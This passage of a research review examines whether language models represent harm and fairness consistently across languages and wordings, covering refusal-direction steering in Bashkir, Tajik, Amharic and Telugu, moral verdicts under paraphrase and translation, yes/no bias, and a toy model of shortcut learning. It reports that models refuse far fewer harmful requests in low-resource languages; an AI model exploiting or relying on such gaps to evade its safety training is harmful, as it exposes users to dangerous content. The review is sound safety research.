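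Transfer from the new languages was uneven. The Belarusian direction influenced refusals in most of the others. The Tajik direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian, so Ivanova overstates the result in reporting that neither it nor the Bashkir direction had a reliable effect anywhere. The Bashkir direction may be imprecise, because the method uses harmful requests that the model tends to refuse, and the model refused only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir.

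Ivanova measured the effect of adding the English direction only on harmful requests, but adding it may also make the model refuse harmless ones. In the example with made-up numbers, adding (3, 0) would raise refusals in the second language from 16 to 98 per cent for harmful requests and from 2 to 84 per cent for harmless ones. A fall in compliance therefore shows that the direction triggers refusals in Bashkir, but not that the model can tell which Bashkir requests should be refused. The experiment also used a single model and relied on machine translations. Ivanova checked these using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

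### Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) did include harmless requests. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 88 per cent in ten languages with plentiful training text and 44 per cent in six with little. A direction built from the ten languages nevertheless distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all 23 languages tested, mostly with an AUC above 0.85. In the languages with little text, harmful requests scored lower along the direction, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. The bell-curve calculation suggests the same pattern for Bashkir and Tajik.

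Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent harm in these languages but do not act on it. Combining steering with a threshold set using a few dozen examples from the language made refusals more accurate in most cases. However, while their classifier flagged 84 per cent of harmful Amharic requests to Qwen2.5 7B, the model still answered many of those after steering.

But the high AUC may partly reflect wording. The harmless requests were everyday instructions from a different source, and word counts alone can separate such collections, as Wang, Wei and colleagues found in English. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this across languages in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained English probes on Qwen2.5 7B twice, once with everyday instructions as the harmless examples and once with XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests have alarming wording,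 like the programmer's question about killing a Python process.

| Language of the test | AUC with everyday instructions | AUC with alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

An AUC of 0.56 is barely better than chance. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed almost the same pattern. The paper describes both XSTest groups as safe, but the collection's contrast group contains unsafe requests, so the probe was presumably separating unsafe requests from safe ones. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in languages with little training text.

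Poor translation could instead explain why the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu but by no more than 0.04 in Arabic and Vietnamese. The researchers checked for this by translating the requests back into English, and found that all three languages had survived about equally well. But this check can miss errors. The translation program might, for example, render "kill a process" with a Telugu verb that applies only to living things. The Telugu request would then be odd or alarming, yet translating it back would restore "kill" and give a perfect score. Requests with misleading wording depend on such double meanings. Telugu also needs about eight tokens for every English word, and with only nine languages the researchers could not separate the effects of long token sequences and scarce training text.

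Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct the translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English direction reappears in each language:

share retained = (local direction · English direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier example, the share is (1 × 4) / (4 × 4), or 25 per cent, even though the directions are parallel. The actual share was below 10 per cent, and sometimes negative, in every combination of model and language except one of the 12, Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 per cent. Most of the cosines were also near zero, so differences in length alone don't explain the low shares.

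These results are hard to reconcile with the high AUCs for Amharic and Swahili that Aziz and colleagues found in models from the same families. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer at which the direction most affected refusals. The two groups also used different requests. Nobody has varied the layer and the requests separately to find out which difference matters more.

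Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the harmful requests to suit local culture. The directions for the literal and rewritten versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. The researchers take this as a sign that the models understand both versions but fail to connect them to refusal. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated both directions by subtracting the same average for safe requests, which itself makes the directions similar.

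### A shared concept of harm or a shared habit of declining

The best evidence for a shared representation of harm comes from languages that a model knows well. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, in English and five Indian languages. They paired every harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, which limits differences in phrasing. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine of 0.90. The change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal was almost at right angles to these harm directions, as Zhao and colleagues' work would suggest.

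Kompella and Mahajan then took requests in the Indian languages that the model had previously answered, and added the harm direction throughout its reply. The model now refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests but only 4 per cent of their harmless counterparts. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful ones. Since the harm direction was added in the same way for harmful and harmless requests, the model must have distinguished between them in those languages. The distinction could still rest on particular words, because Kompella and Mahajan report no lexical baseline. The model also reasons mostly in English before it answers, which may help an intervention work in every language.

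Refusal is shared across more languages than the concept of harm is. The English refusal direction makes the model refuse even in Bashkir, a language in which it seldom refuses without this intervention. There is good evidence that models recognise harm itself in languages such as French and Hindi, but in Amharic or Telugu the evidence becomes doubtful when harmless requests sound dangerous. Even the harm that these languages share may not be a single concept, since harm directions in English vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do.

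Almost all the requests were first written in English, so they mainly test whether models refuse in other languages what an English-speaking developer would want them to refuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research that separates harms recognised globally from those specific to one place, and reports that models acting as judges in 28 languages have trouble with subtle harms such as microaggressions. A model could refuse every translated request about weapons and still fail to recognise an insult that only local readers understand.

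The question about the cake would be a more direct test in other languages. Researchers could add the English harm direction to a harmless request in Bashkir and ask the model, in Bashkir, whether the request could hurt anyone. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes", the direction would be changing the model's judgment of harm in Bashkir, whereas if the model only apologised, the direction would just be making it refuse.

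## Whether moral judgments survive translation and rewording

Experiments on hidden states need access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give for their strongest models. But anyone who can chat with such a model can give it the story of the foreman's envelope, then reword it or translate it into Chinese and ask again. If the verdict depends on what the foreman did, it should stay the same. These tests cover newer and larger models than most of the work on probes and steering, and some include people for comparison. However, they show only the model's answer, which can change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to how the model represents unfairness.

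### How often a model disagrees with itself

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they predict, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Any comparison between languages therefore needs a baseline for how often a model's answers to the same text differ between runs.

Suppose researchers give a model 100 dilemmas in English and in Chinese, and 21 verdicts differ. In English, the model always gives the same verdict on 70 of the dilemmas and answers "wrong" half the time on the other 30. Two runs on the same English text will differ on 30 × 0.5 = 15 dilemmas on average, and an English and a Chinese run would differ just as often if language had no effect. Another model might also give different verdicts on 21 dilemmas between the languages but hardly ever change its verdict between English runs.

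| Verdicts that differ, out of 100 | Undecided model | Decided model |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same English text | 15 | 2 |
| English text and English paraphrase | 19 | 4 |
| English text and Chinese translation | 21 | 21 |
| Translation minus paraphrase | 2 | 17 |

For the undecided model, translation changes only 2 more verdicts in 100 than rewording does, which could easily be chance. For the decided model, 17 of the 21 changes need an explanation that involves Chinese or the translation.

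Some researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time. This removes the disagreement between runs but doesn't make the model's underlying preference any stronger. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.51, it will return the same verdict on every run, but a slight change of wording could reverse it. The paraphrase baseline is therefore most important in studies at temperature zero.

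### Rewording the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured both kinds of instability in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Another model then edited the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the whole story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language.

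| Model | Verdict not the same in all three runs | Changed by a surface edit | Changed by a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own on verdicts, most clearly in GPT-4.1, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they change verdicts about as often as chance variation does. The two rates are measured differently. The repeated-run measure counts a story if any of three runs differs, whereas the edit measure compares a single run of each edited story with the majority verdict on the original. A model that departs from its usual verdict 4 per cent of the time would score about 12 per cent on the first measure but only about 4 per cent on the second. The proper baseline for surface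 edits is therefore well below the repeated-run figures in the table.

Judgments change too often after a shift in point of view for chance variation to explain. The researchers suggest that models treat the narrative perspective as information about the social situation. However, changing the point of view meant rewriting the whole text and adapting the question to the new format, whereas a surface edit changed at most one sentence. Rewording the whole text while keeping the same narrator would show how much of the effect comes from perspective. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, because a reader may trust an outside narrator more than someone defending their own conduct.

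Most of the instability is in close cases. Across all the edits to the stories, 54 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 9 per cent of verdicts against the other party. In one close case, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his question to the forum at the end of the post, three of the four models began to blame him.

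Newer models appear steadier on medical dilemmas. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) reworded 50 cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They paraphrased only the phrases that express a value, such as a patient's wish, and varied the share of words changed from 20 to 100 per cent. At every level, fewer than 9 per cent of answers on average departed from the usual recommendation, compared with 3 per cent when the text stayed the same. The differences between these rates were not statistically significant, although the test compares ranks and could miss an effect confined to a few cases.

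The researchers also reversed the value phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The recommendations then changed much more often. Together with the stability under paraphrase, this is better evidence that the models respond to the patient's wishes than stability alone would be. It does not show that they would recognise the same dilemma in an entirely new description, because the rest of each case kept the same wording.

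### Yes, no and the order of the options

A model's verdict may also change when the story stays the same and only the answer format differs. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about language models' moral judgments therefore do not hold up.

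People seem less affected by rewording than language models. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. Unlike people, most models leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so reversing the question reversed their advice.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the causes in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The models gave more than 1.3 million answers about twenty dilemmas. For each proposed action, Huang compared two probabilities:

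bias = P("yes" to "do you approve?") − P("no" to "do you oppose?")

A consistent model has a bias of 0 because it says it approves of actions as often as it says it does not oppose them. If a model answers "yes" to the approval question 5 per cent of the time and "no" to the opposition question 96 per cent of the time, its bias is −0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this average bias when it answered without extended reasoning and the prompt listed "yes" before "no". It would have seemed to reject nearly every proposal if asked only about approval, and to accept nearly every proposal if asked only about opposition.

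To separate the effect of the word "no" from that of its position, Huang also listed "no" first. The reported components imply a bias of −0.49 in that order. The average of −0.91 and −0.49 is −0.70, which measures the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures the bias toward whichever option comes last. Extended reasoning brought the original bias of −0.91 about 0.70 closer to zero.

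GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes/no test, scoring −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured the answer that affirmed the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing, and scored +0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The model may also lean towards the word "no", which would cancel the tendency to affirm on the ordinary test and explain the low score there.

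These effects occur mainly when a model has almost no preference between the options in a dilemma. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but its preferences were so strong that the test could hardly have detected a greater susceptibility.

Huang then let models state a decision in their own words, and other models classified it. About 97.5 per cent of the replies committed to one of the two courses of action, and two families of classifying models agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. The decisions also correlated with the models' earlier ratings on numerical scales, typically at 0.87. A model can therefore have a fairly stable judgment and still contradict itself when it has to answer yes or no, so such contradictions are poor evidence against a stable moral representation.

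Free text does not always help. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the Reddit story, with no instruction to judge it, 55 per cent of verdicts changed and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. Huang's models had to choose between two courses of action, but a model given no question may comfort or advise the writer instead, and a classifier then has to infer whom it would have blamed. Two people who labelled a sample of these replies agreed on the category only 66 per cent of the time.

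### Swapping action and inaction

Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In their final study, which used everyday dilemmas, people showed neither this bias nor the bias towards answering "no", according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested this preference on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can end a badly injured deer's suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model has to say whether the friend should kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether to stop the friend. To end the deer's suffering in both versions, the model has to answer "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer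 alive in the first version and lets it die in the second.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger models in each family chose inaction in both versions less often. The rates would be lower on more typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which ethical theories seemed to disagree. The average rate across all eight models they tested was 30 per cent on these scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of the larger collection.

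In this design, "no" always means inaction, so a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same result as a preference for inaction. Adding versions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would distinguish the two.

It is also debatable whether these answers are inconsistent. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, or that stopping a friend requires a stronger reason than not giving an instruction. On such views, the two versions differ morally even though the possible outcomes are the same. Whether swapping action and inaction preserves the moral content therefore depends on the moral theory, which is not true of replacing "(A)" with "Case 1".

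### Asking the same question in several languages

Early comparisons between languages mostly used questionnaires and standard dilemmas. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1, the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages. The scores varied considerably with language. Some models adapted to different contexts, while others had biases that Aksoy attributes to their training data. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It also found that models' preferences varied with language, and that they often differed from human preferences. A model may use a rating scale or an option label differently in Arabic and in English, so neither result establishes that the models have different moral concepts in different languages.

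Farid and colleagues made a broader comparison of 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in six languages. They translated ETHICS and MoralExceptQA (a set of stories about breaking rules) from English, and CMoralEval from Chinese. Their fourth dataset, UniMoral, has dilemmas and labels from speakers of each language.

On the translated English scenarios, models' verdicts differed between English and Spanish 18 per cent of the time, between English and Russian 20 per cent, and between English and Chinese 21 per cent. This analysis compares languages only with one another, so either of the models in the worked example could have produced the 21 per cent. On UniMoral, the rates among English, Spanish and Russian were only 9 to 13 per cent.

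Farid and colleagues emphasise that models usually match human labels best in English. On UniMoral, the F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They argue that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can explain these differences, since UniMoral has no translated labels. But the models' verdicts in English and Russian differed on at most 13 per cent of items, which can hardly account for the whole 0.18 drop in F1 between them. At least part of the drop probably comes from the labels, which may be harder to predict in Russian, or from how the scoring treats unusable replies. On CMoralEval, the highest score in any language was 0.51, close to what guessing would score if half of the proposed actions are acceptable, so the order of the languages there means little.

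The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. When another model classified Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning, the most common category in five of the six languages was utilitarian, meaning based on an act's effects on well-being. In Hindi, the most common category was arguments from duty.

*Cross-Lingual Fairness Drift in LLM Moral Reasoning* (2026) found larger differences in reasoning. Five models responded to 50 dilemmas in English, Spanish, Korean and Mandarin, and the researchers scored the responses on seven criteria. Reasoning from consequences scored an average of 0.11 higher outside English, and the largest fall in the score for cultural grounding was 88 per cent. These scores measure how models justify their answers, so they do not show how often the verdict would change.

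### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

A model given a story in Chinese normally reasons about it in Chinese too. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separates reading from reasoning by giving nine models stories in one language and telling them to reason in either English or Chinese. It uses 847 Reddit stories and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. The maximum share of verdicts that changed with the language ranged from 16 to 37 per cent across models.

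On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of narrators blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The paper therefore calls the reasoning language the dominant factor. However, both changes altered about the same number of individual verdicts, and on the Chinese stories several models changed more verdicts when the story's language changed than when the reasoning language did.

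These results are consistent with each other if translating a story changes verdicts in both directions. Suppose translation turns 10 of 100 verdicts from "at fault" to "not at fault" and 8 the other way. The share of narrators blamed has then fallen by only 2 points, although 18 verdicts have changed. If the model was nearly undecided about those stories, any change in wording would produce a similar mix. Changes mostly in one direction suggest that the model has become more lenient or more severe.

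The models were on average more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. To test whether their priorities had also changed, the researchers estimated how strongly seven moral considerations, such as care and loyalty, predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations stayed similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, which is roughly the result of swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of seven. The researchers conclude that the models keep the same priorities in Chinese but apply them less strictly.

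If this is right, much of the disagreement between the languages can be explained without a separate moral representation for each. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the moral considerations by having five language models score the stories, and three of those were among the nine models being tested. The leniency may also have causes unrelated to morality. The models' reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long as in English, and the instructions told them to be native Chinese speakers, which may have encouraged them to play a part. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

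Stories translated with a different program gave a similar pattern, so the result does not depend on one translator. The models ran once at temperature zero, so comparing verdicts on two Chinese translations of the same story would be an especially useful paraphrase baseline.

People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often favouring the option with better overall consequences. This alone doesn't show that a bilingual person has two concepts of harm, and a similar shift in a model's judgments doesn't show that the model does.

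### What can change a verdict

Suppose a model labels a foreman's division of a bonus unfair in English but acceptable in Chinese. This difference could have at least five causes, and each needs its own test.

| Possible cause | What may have happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor comprehension | The model lost track of who did the work | Ask in Chinese who worked and who got the money |
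| Translation error | The Chinese text no longer makes clear that the bonus was for the joint work | Have native speakers check it, and try another translation |
| An inferred local norm | The model assumed that Chinese readers expect an employer to favour relatives | State the same country and workplace rules in both versions |
| A response habit | The model answers "no" more often in Chinese | Reverse the question, then ask for a decision in free text |
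| A different moral representation | The model understood the facts and the norms but still does not treat the division as unfair | Rule out the other causes, then test probes and steering across languages |

Even a careful translation can add information. Chinese normally uses different words for an older and a younger sister, so a translator has to decide whether Tom married the foreman's older or younger sister. A reader who thinks the foreman owes an older sister more deference may judge the gift to her husband slightly differently.

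Many failures in Arabic and Hindi are probably due to poor comprehension. Farid and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models improved most in these languages, though Gemma 4 models did not show this pattern. In one of their examples, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. In Arabic, the model rejected this explanation on the grounds that continuing with the trainer would be pointless, which is a reason to stop. In Russian, it accepted the explanation, as it did in English, but wrongly suggested that the trainer was inefficient, a mistake that comparing only the verdicts would miss.

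Translation errors are harder to exclude. Farid and colleagues checked their translations by comparing vectors from LaBSE, which placed versions of the same scenario close together. LaBSE was built to do this, so the check can reveal a badly wrong translation but may miss a small change that matters morally.

There is less evidence that the models infer local norms. Farid and colleagues compared models' choices on UniMoral with the moral values of the people who labelled the dilemmas in each language. They found few links, and how much these people valued care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

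### What a constant verdict can hide

Developers can make a model's answers more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself had scored. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of difficult dilemmas, down from 14.3 per cent. But the model still tended to side with the narrator. When given each side of a conflict separately, it supported both narrators in 44 per cent of cases, about as often as before training. It also accepted misleading framing from users slightly more often.

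A model can answer a question the same way every time even when the question is hard. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models for a recommendation in each of 50 medical cases, repeating each request ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The 25 physicians who considered the same cases often disagreed, and in 24 cases neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of them. The models' answers also depended on the version, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 usually giving different recommendations in 6 of the 50 cases.

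A model may also give the same verdict in every language because it has learned a simple policy, such as condemning any payment to a relative. Farid and colleagues found that only about 3 per cent of the text in one model's English answers matched its training data word for word. The model was therefore not mainly copying, but this does not rule out a learned policy, which a model can follow without repeating any sentence from its training text.

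To detect such a policy, researchers need to change a story in ways that should change the verdict. In the envelope story, they could have Tom do all nine days' work alone but still be married to the foreman's sister. A model that labels every payment to a relative unfair would give that verdict on both versions, in English and in Chinese. It would pass every test of translation and paraphrase but fail on the edited story, where Tom earned the whole bonus.

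## What each answer predicts about value training

No developer can train a model on every unfair act that someone might describe. Suppose a developer writes several hundred short English stories in which an employer favours a relative, puts the word "unfair" in each one, and trains a model to object. Whether the model will also object to the foreman's envelope, in English or in Chinese, depends on what the training has changed inside it. There are four main possibilities:

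- The model has only word associations, and training strengthens some of them.
- The model has a concept of unfairness that works across wordings and languages, and training attaches the objection to that concept.
- The model has such a concept, but training bypasses it and attaches the objection to an easier cue, such as the word "unfair" or the form of the stories.
- The model has a general representation of good and bad that works across wordings and languages but covers manners and workmanship as well as justice, and training attaches the objection to that.

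| Test after training | Only word associations | Concept attached | Concept bypassed | General evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | Objects if the words are similar | Objects | Objects if the cue is there | Objects |
| Chinese sentence with 不公平 | Objects if the model links 不公平 to "unfair" | Objects | Objects if the Chinese text triggers the cue | Objects |
| Unfamiliar situation, such as a biased referee | Objects if familiar words recur | Objects | Objects if the cue is there | Objects, and is harsher on bad manners too |
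| Envelope story, with no moral word | Does not object | Objects | Does not object | Objects |
| Harmful training, to approve of favouritism | Spreads to similar wording | Spreads to other unfair acts in every language | Shows only when the cue is there | Spreads to cruelty, rudeness and carelessness |

The envelope story is a more informative test than the Chinese sentence, because a model could link 不公平 to "unfair" as a pair of words without representing what they describe. But if the model doesn't object to the story, researchers can't tell from its behaviour whether it lacks the concept or training bypassed it. They would have to look for the concept in the model's hidden states, or test whether better training examples solve the problem. To distinguish a concept of unfairness from a general sense of good and bad, they would have to test whether the model has also become harsher on rude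 guests and badly pitched tents.

The same model may fit different descriptions for different concepts and languages. In English, the compositional pairs are evidence against word associations alone, while the heads that Liga and colleagues studied fit general evaluation best. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Some treat moral judgment as a separate domain, and others treat it as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. There is also some evidence of bypassing. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models formed a broad representation of moral content during pretraining, but their refusals drew on only a narrow part of it that concerned harm.

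### A toy model of training on a few phrasings

A small calculation illustrates how training can bypass a concept that a model already has. It is not a description of any real network. Suppose every unfair story has a concept signal of strength a, which is the same in all phrasings, and a wording signal of strength b, which is different in each of k phrasings. Fair stories have the same signals with a minus sign. Training has to find a weight u for the concept and a weight v for each phrasing, so that every unfair story gets a response of 1:

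a × u + b × v = 1

Many combinations of weights satisfy this. The smallest-norm fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, u² + k × v². Khani and Liang (2020) analyse the same kind of fit in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, because earlier research had found that the standard training procedure tends towards it.

To find the smallest sum, imagine raising u by a tiny amount e/a and lowering every v by e/b, which leaves all the responses at 1. The sum of squares rises by about 2ue/a and falls by about 2kve/b. At the minimum these must be equal, so v = b × u / (k × a). Putting this into the first equation gives the concept's contribution to the response:

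a × u = a² / (a² + b²/k)

A new phrasing has a wording signal that training never gave any weight, so the concept's contribution is its whole response. With a = 1 and b = 2, the results are:

| Phrasings in training | Response to trained phrasings | Response to a new phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 396 | 1 | 0.99 |

With one phrasing, the weights are 0.2 for the concept and 0.4 for the wording, and their squares sum to 0.2. Using only the concept would require a weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1, and using only the wording would require a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.25. The fit relies more on the wording because its signal is stronger and so needs less weight. More phrasings favor the concept, since one concept weight serves all of them.

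If the model has only word associations, a is 0 and training on more phrasings does not help. In this calculation, models with the same concept can differ in how much their training attaches to it rather than bypassing it, depending on how varied the training examples are.

Training on many English paraphrases may still not carry over fully to Chinese stories. Suppose another signal of unfairness, with strength d, appears in all English stories but in no Chinese ones. The response to a Chinese story is then a² / (a² + d² + b²/k). With d = 1, it stays below 0.5 however many English phrasings the developer adds. Training in m languages, with k phrasings in each, replaces d² with d²/m and b²/k with b²/(mk). With four languages and very many phrasings in each, the response in a fifth language would be close to 0.8.

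Contrasting stories work much better than paraphrases. Suppose the developer adds a story with the same wording signal in which Tom did all nine days' work alone. The concept signal is then −a, and the correct response is −1. The fit must satisfy a × u + b × v = 1 and −a × u + b × v = −1. Adding the equations gives v = 0, so the whole response has to come from the concept, and a new phrasing of the original story gets a response of 1 after training on one pair.

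### What the toy model leaves out

The calculation assumes that phrasings have nothing in common, but a hundred stories written from one template may count as little more than one phrasing. The calculation also treats the strengths of the signals as fixed, although training can change a model's representations. A response of 0.2 might be enough to change the verdict of a model that was nearly undecided but not to overcome a strong tendency to approve, so it does not mean a 20 per cent chance of objecting.

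The toy model also has no random errors and too few examples to determine every weight. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear fits with more data. When there are enough examples to determine every weight, an ordinary fit does not on average rely on a misleading cue. Adding a penalty on large weights, which often improves accuracy, makes the fit rely on the cue again. They proved that some reliance remains even when the penalty is chosen to give the best accuracy on familiar kinds of data. A developer who tunes training for accuracy on more stories of the same kind would therefore tend to choose a model that relies partly on the stories' wording.

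Large networks may rely on available cues more than linear fits do. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a cue predicts the answer from how available it is to the network, which is roughly what a and b stand for in the toy model. The paper found that nonlinear networks favoured available cues more strongly than linear ones did, and that greater depth increased the bias.

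### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise boats by the blue water behind them and fail on a boat in a car park. In value training, a model could similarly learn to rely on the word "unfair" and fail to recognise unfairness described without it.

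Adding a few contrasting stories may not remove a shortcut, because a large network can memorise them as exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated data in which a misleading cue agreed with the correct answer in 90 per cent of 3,000 examples, and gave the exceptions extra weight in training. The best small model was wrong on 28.5 per cent of new examples from the group it did worst on, compared with about 55 per cent for very large models. The large models had fitted every training example by using the cue for the majority and memorising the rest.

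When exceptions made up half of the data, large models did better than small ones. Discarding most of the majority examples worked much better than giving the exceptions extra weight. This suggests that adding ten contrasting stories about employers to a thousand ordinary ones might have little effect, while using equal numbers of each could have a large one. However, the evidence comes from simulations and image classifiers, and a language model that already has a strong concept of unfairness may need fewer contrasting stories.

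Removing the obvious cue can also make a model rely more on another superficial one. When Khani and Liang stopped a network from using hair colour to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, it relied more on earrings. Likewise, if a developer deletes "unfair" from every story, the model may learn to object whenever a story mentions a relative.

### Whether capable models converge on the same concepts

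Shortcuts would be less of a concern if capable models reliably formed the concepts that people use and training could easily attach to those concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis addresses the first condition. The review *Natural Abstractions* summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The temperature of a gas is a typical example, because it is useful for prediction no matter who is predicting.

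Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this for two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions but may use different internal variables. One reasoner's variable can always be translated into the other's if it at least approximately meets two conditions: it accounts for what the parts of a system have in common, and it can be inferred from any one of those parts. Temperature fits well, since a thermometer in any corner of a room gives about the same reading. Unfairness fits less well. It might be inferred from Anna's anger or from her workmates' comments, but not from any single sentence of the envelope story. The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such variables in a real network.

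*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Finally, networks are biased toward simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ones that a large model could learn.

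Some of Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. For each captioned picture in a set, they found the most similar captions according to a language model and the most similar pictures according to an image model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

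Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Wider models score higher on several measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. After they corrected for this by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recomputing the scores, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items differed from model to model.

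The measures may partly explain that contrast, since *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such comparisons change both the scale and the kind of structure they measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that useful abstractions depend on an observer's senses. Huh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. Both objections matter less for a model that reads English and Chinese, since people can describe injustice in either language. Such a model also learns from human writing, so it could share human moral concepts even if not every possible mind would form them. A more serious objection is that several abstractions may be about equally useful. Equality,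 proportion and need can all help predict what people will call fair, and a model that has learned one of them may gain little from learning the others.

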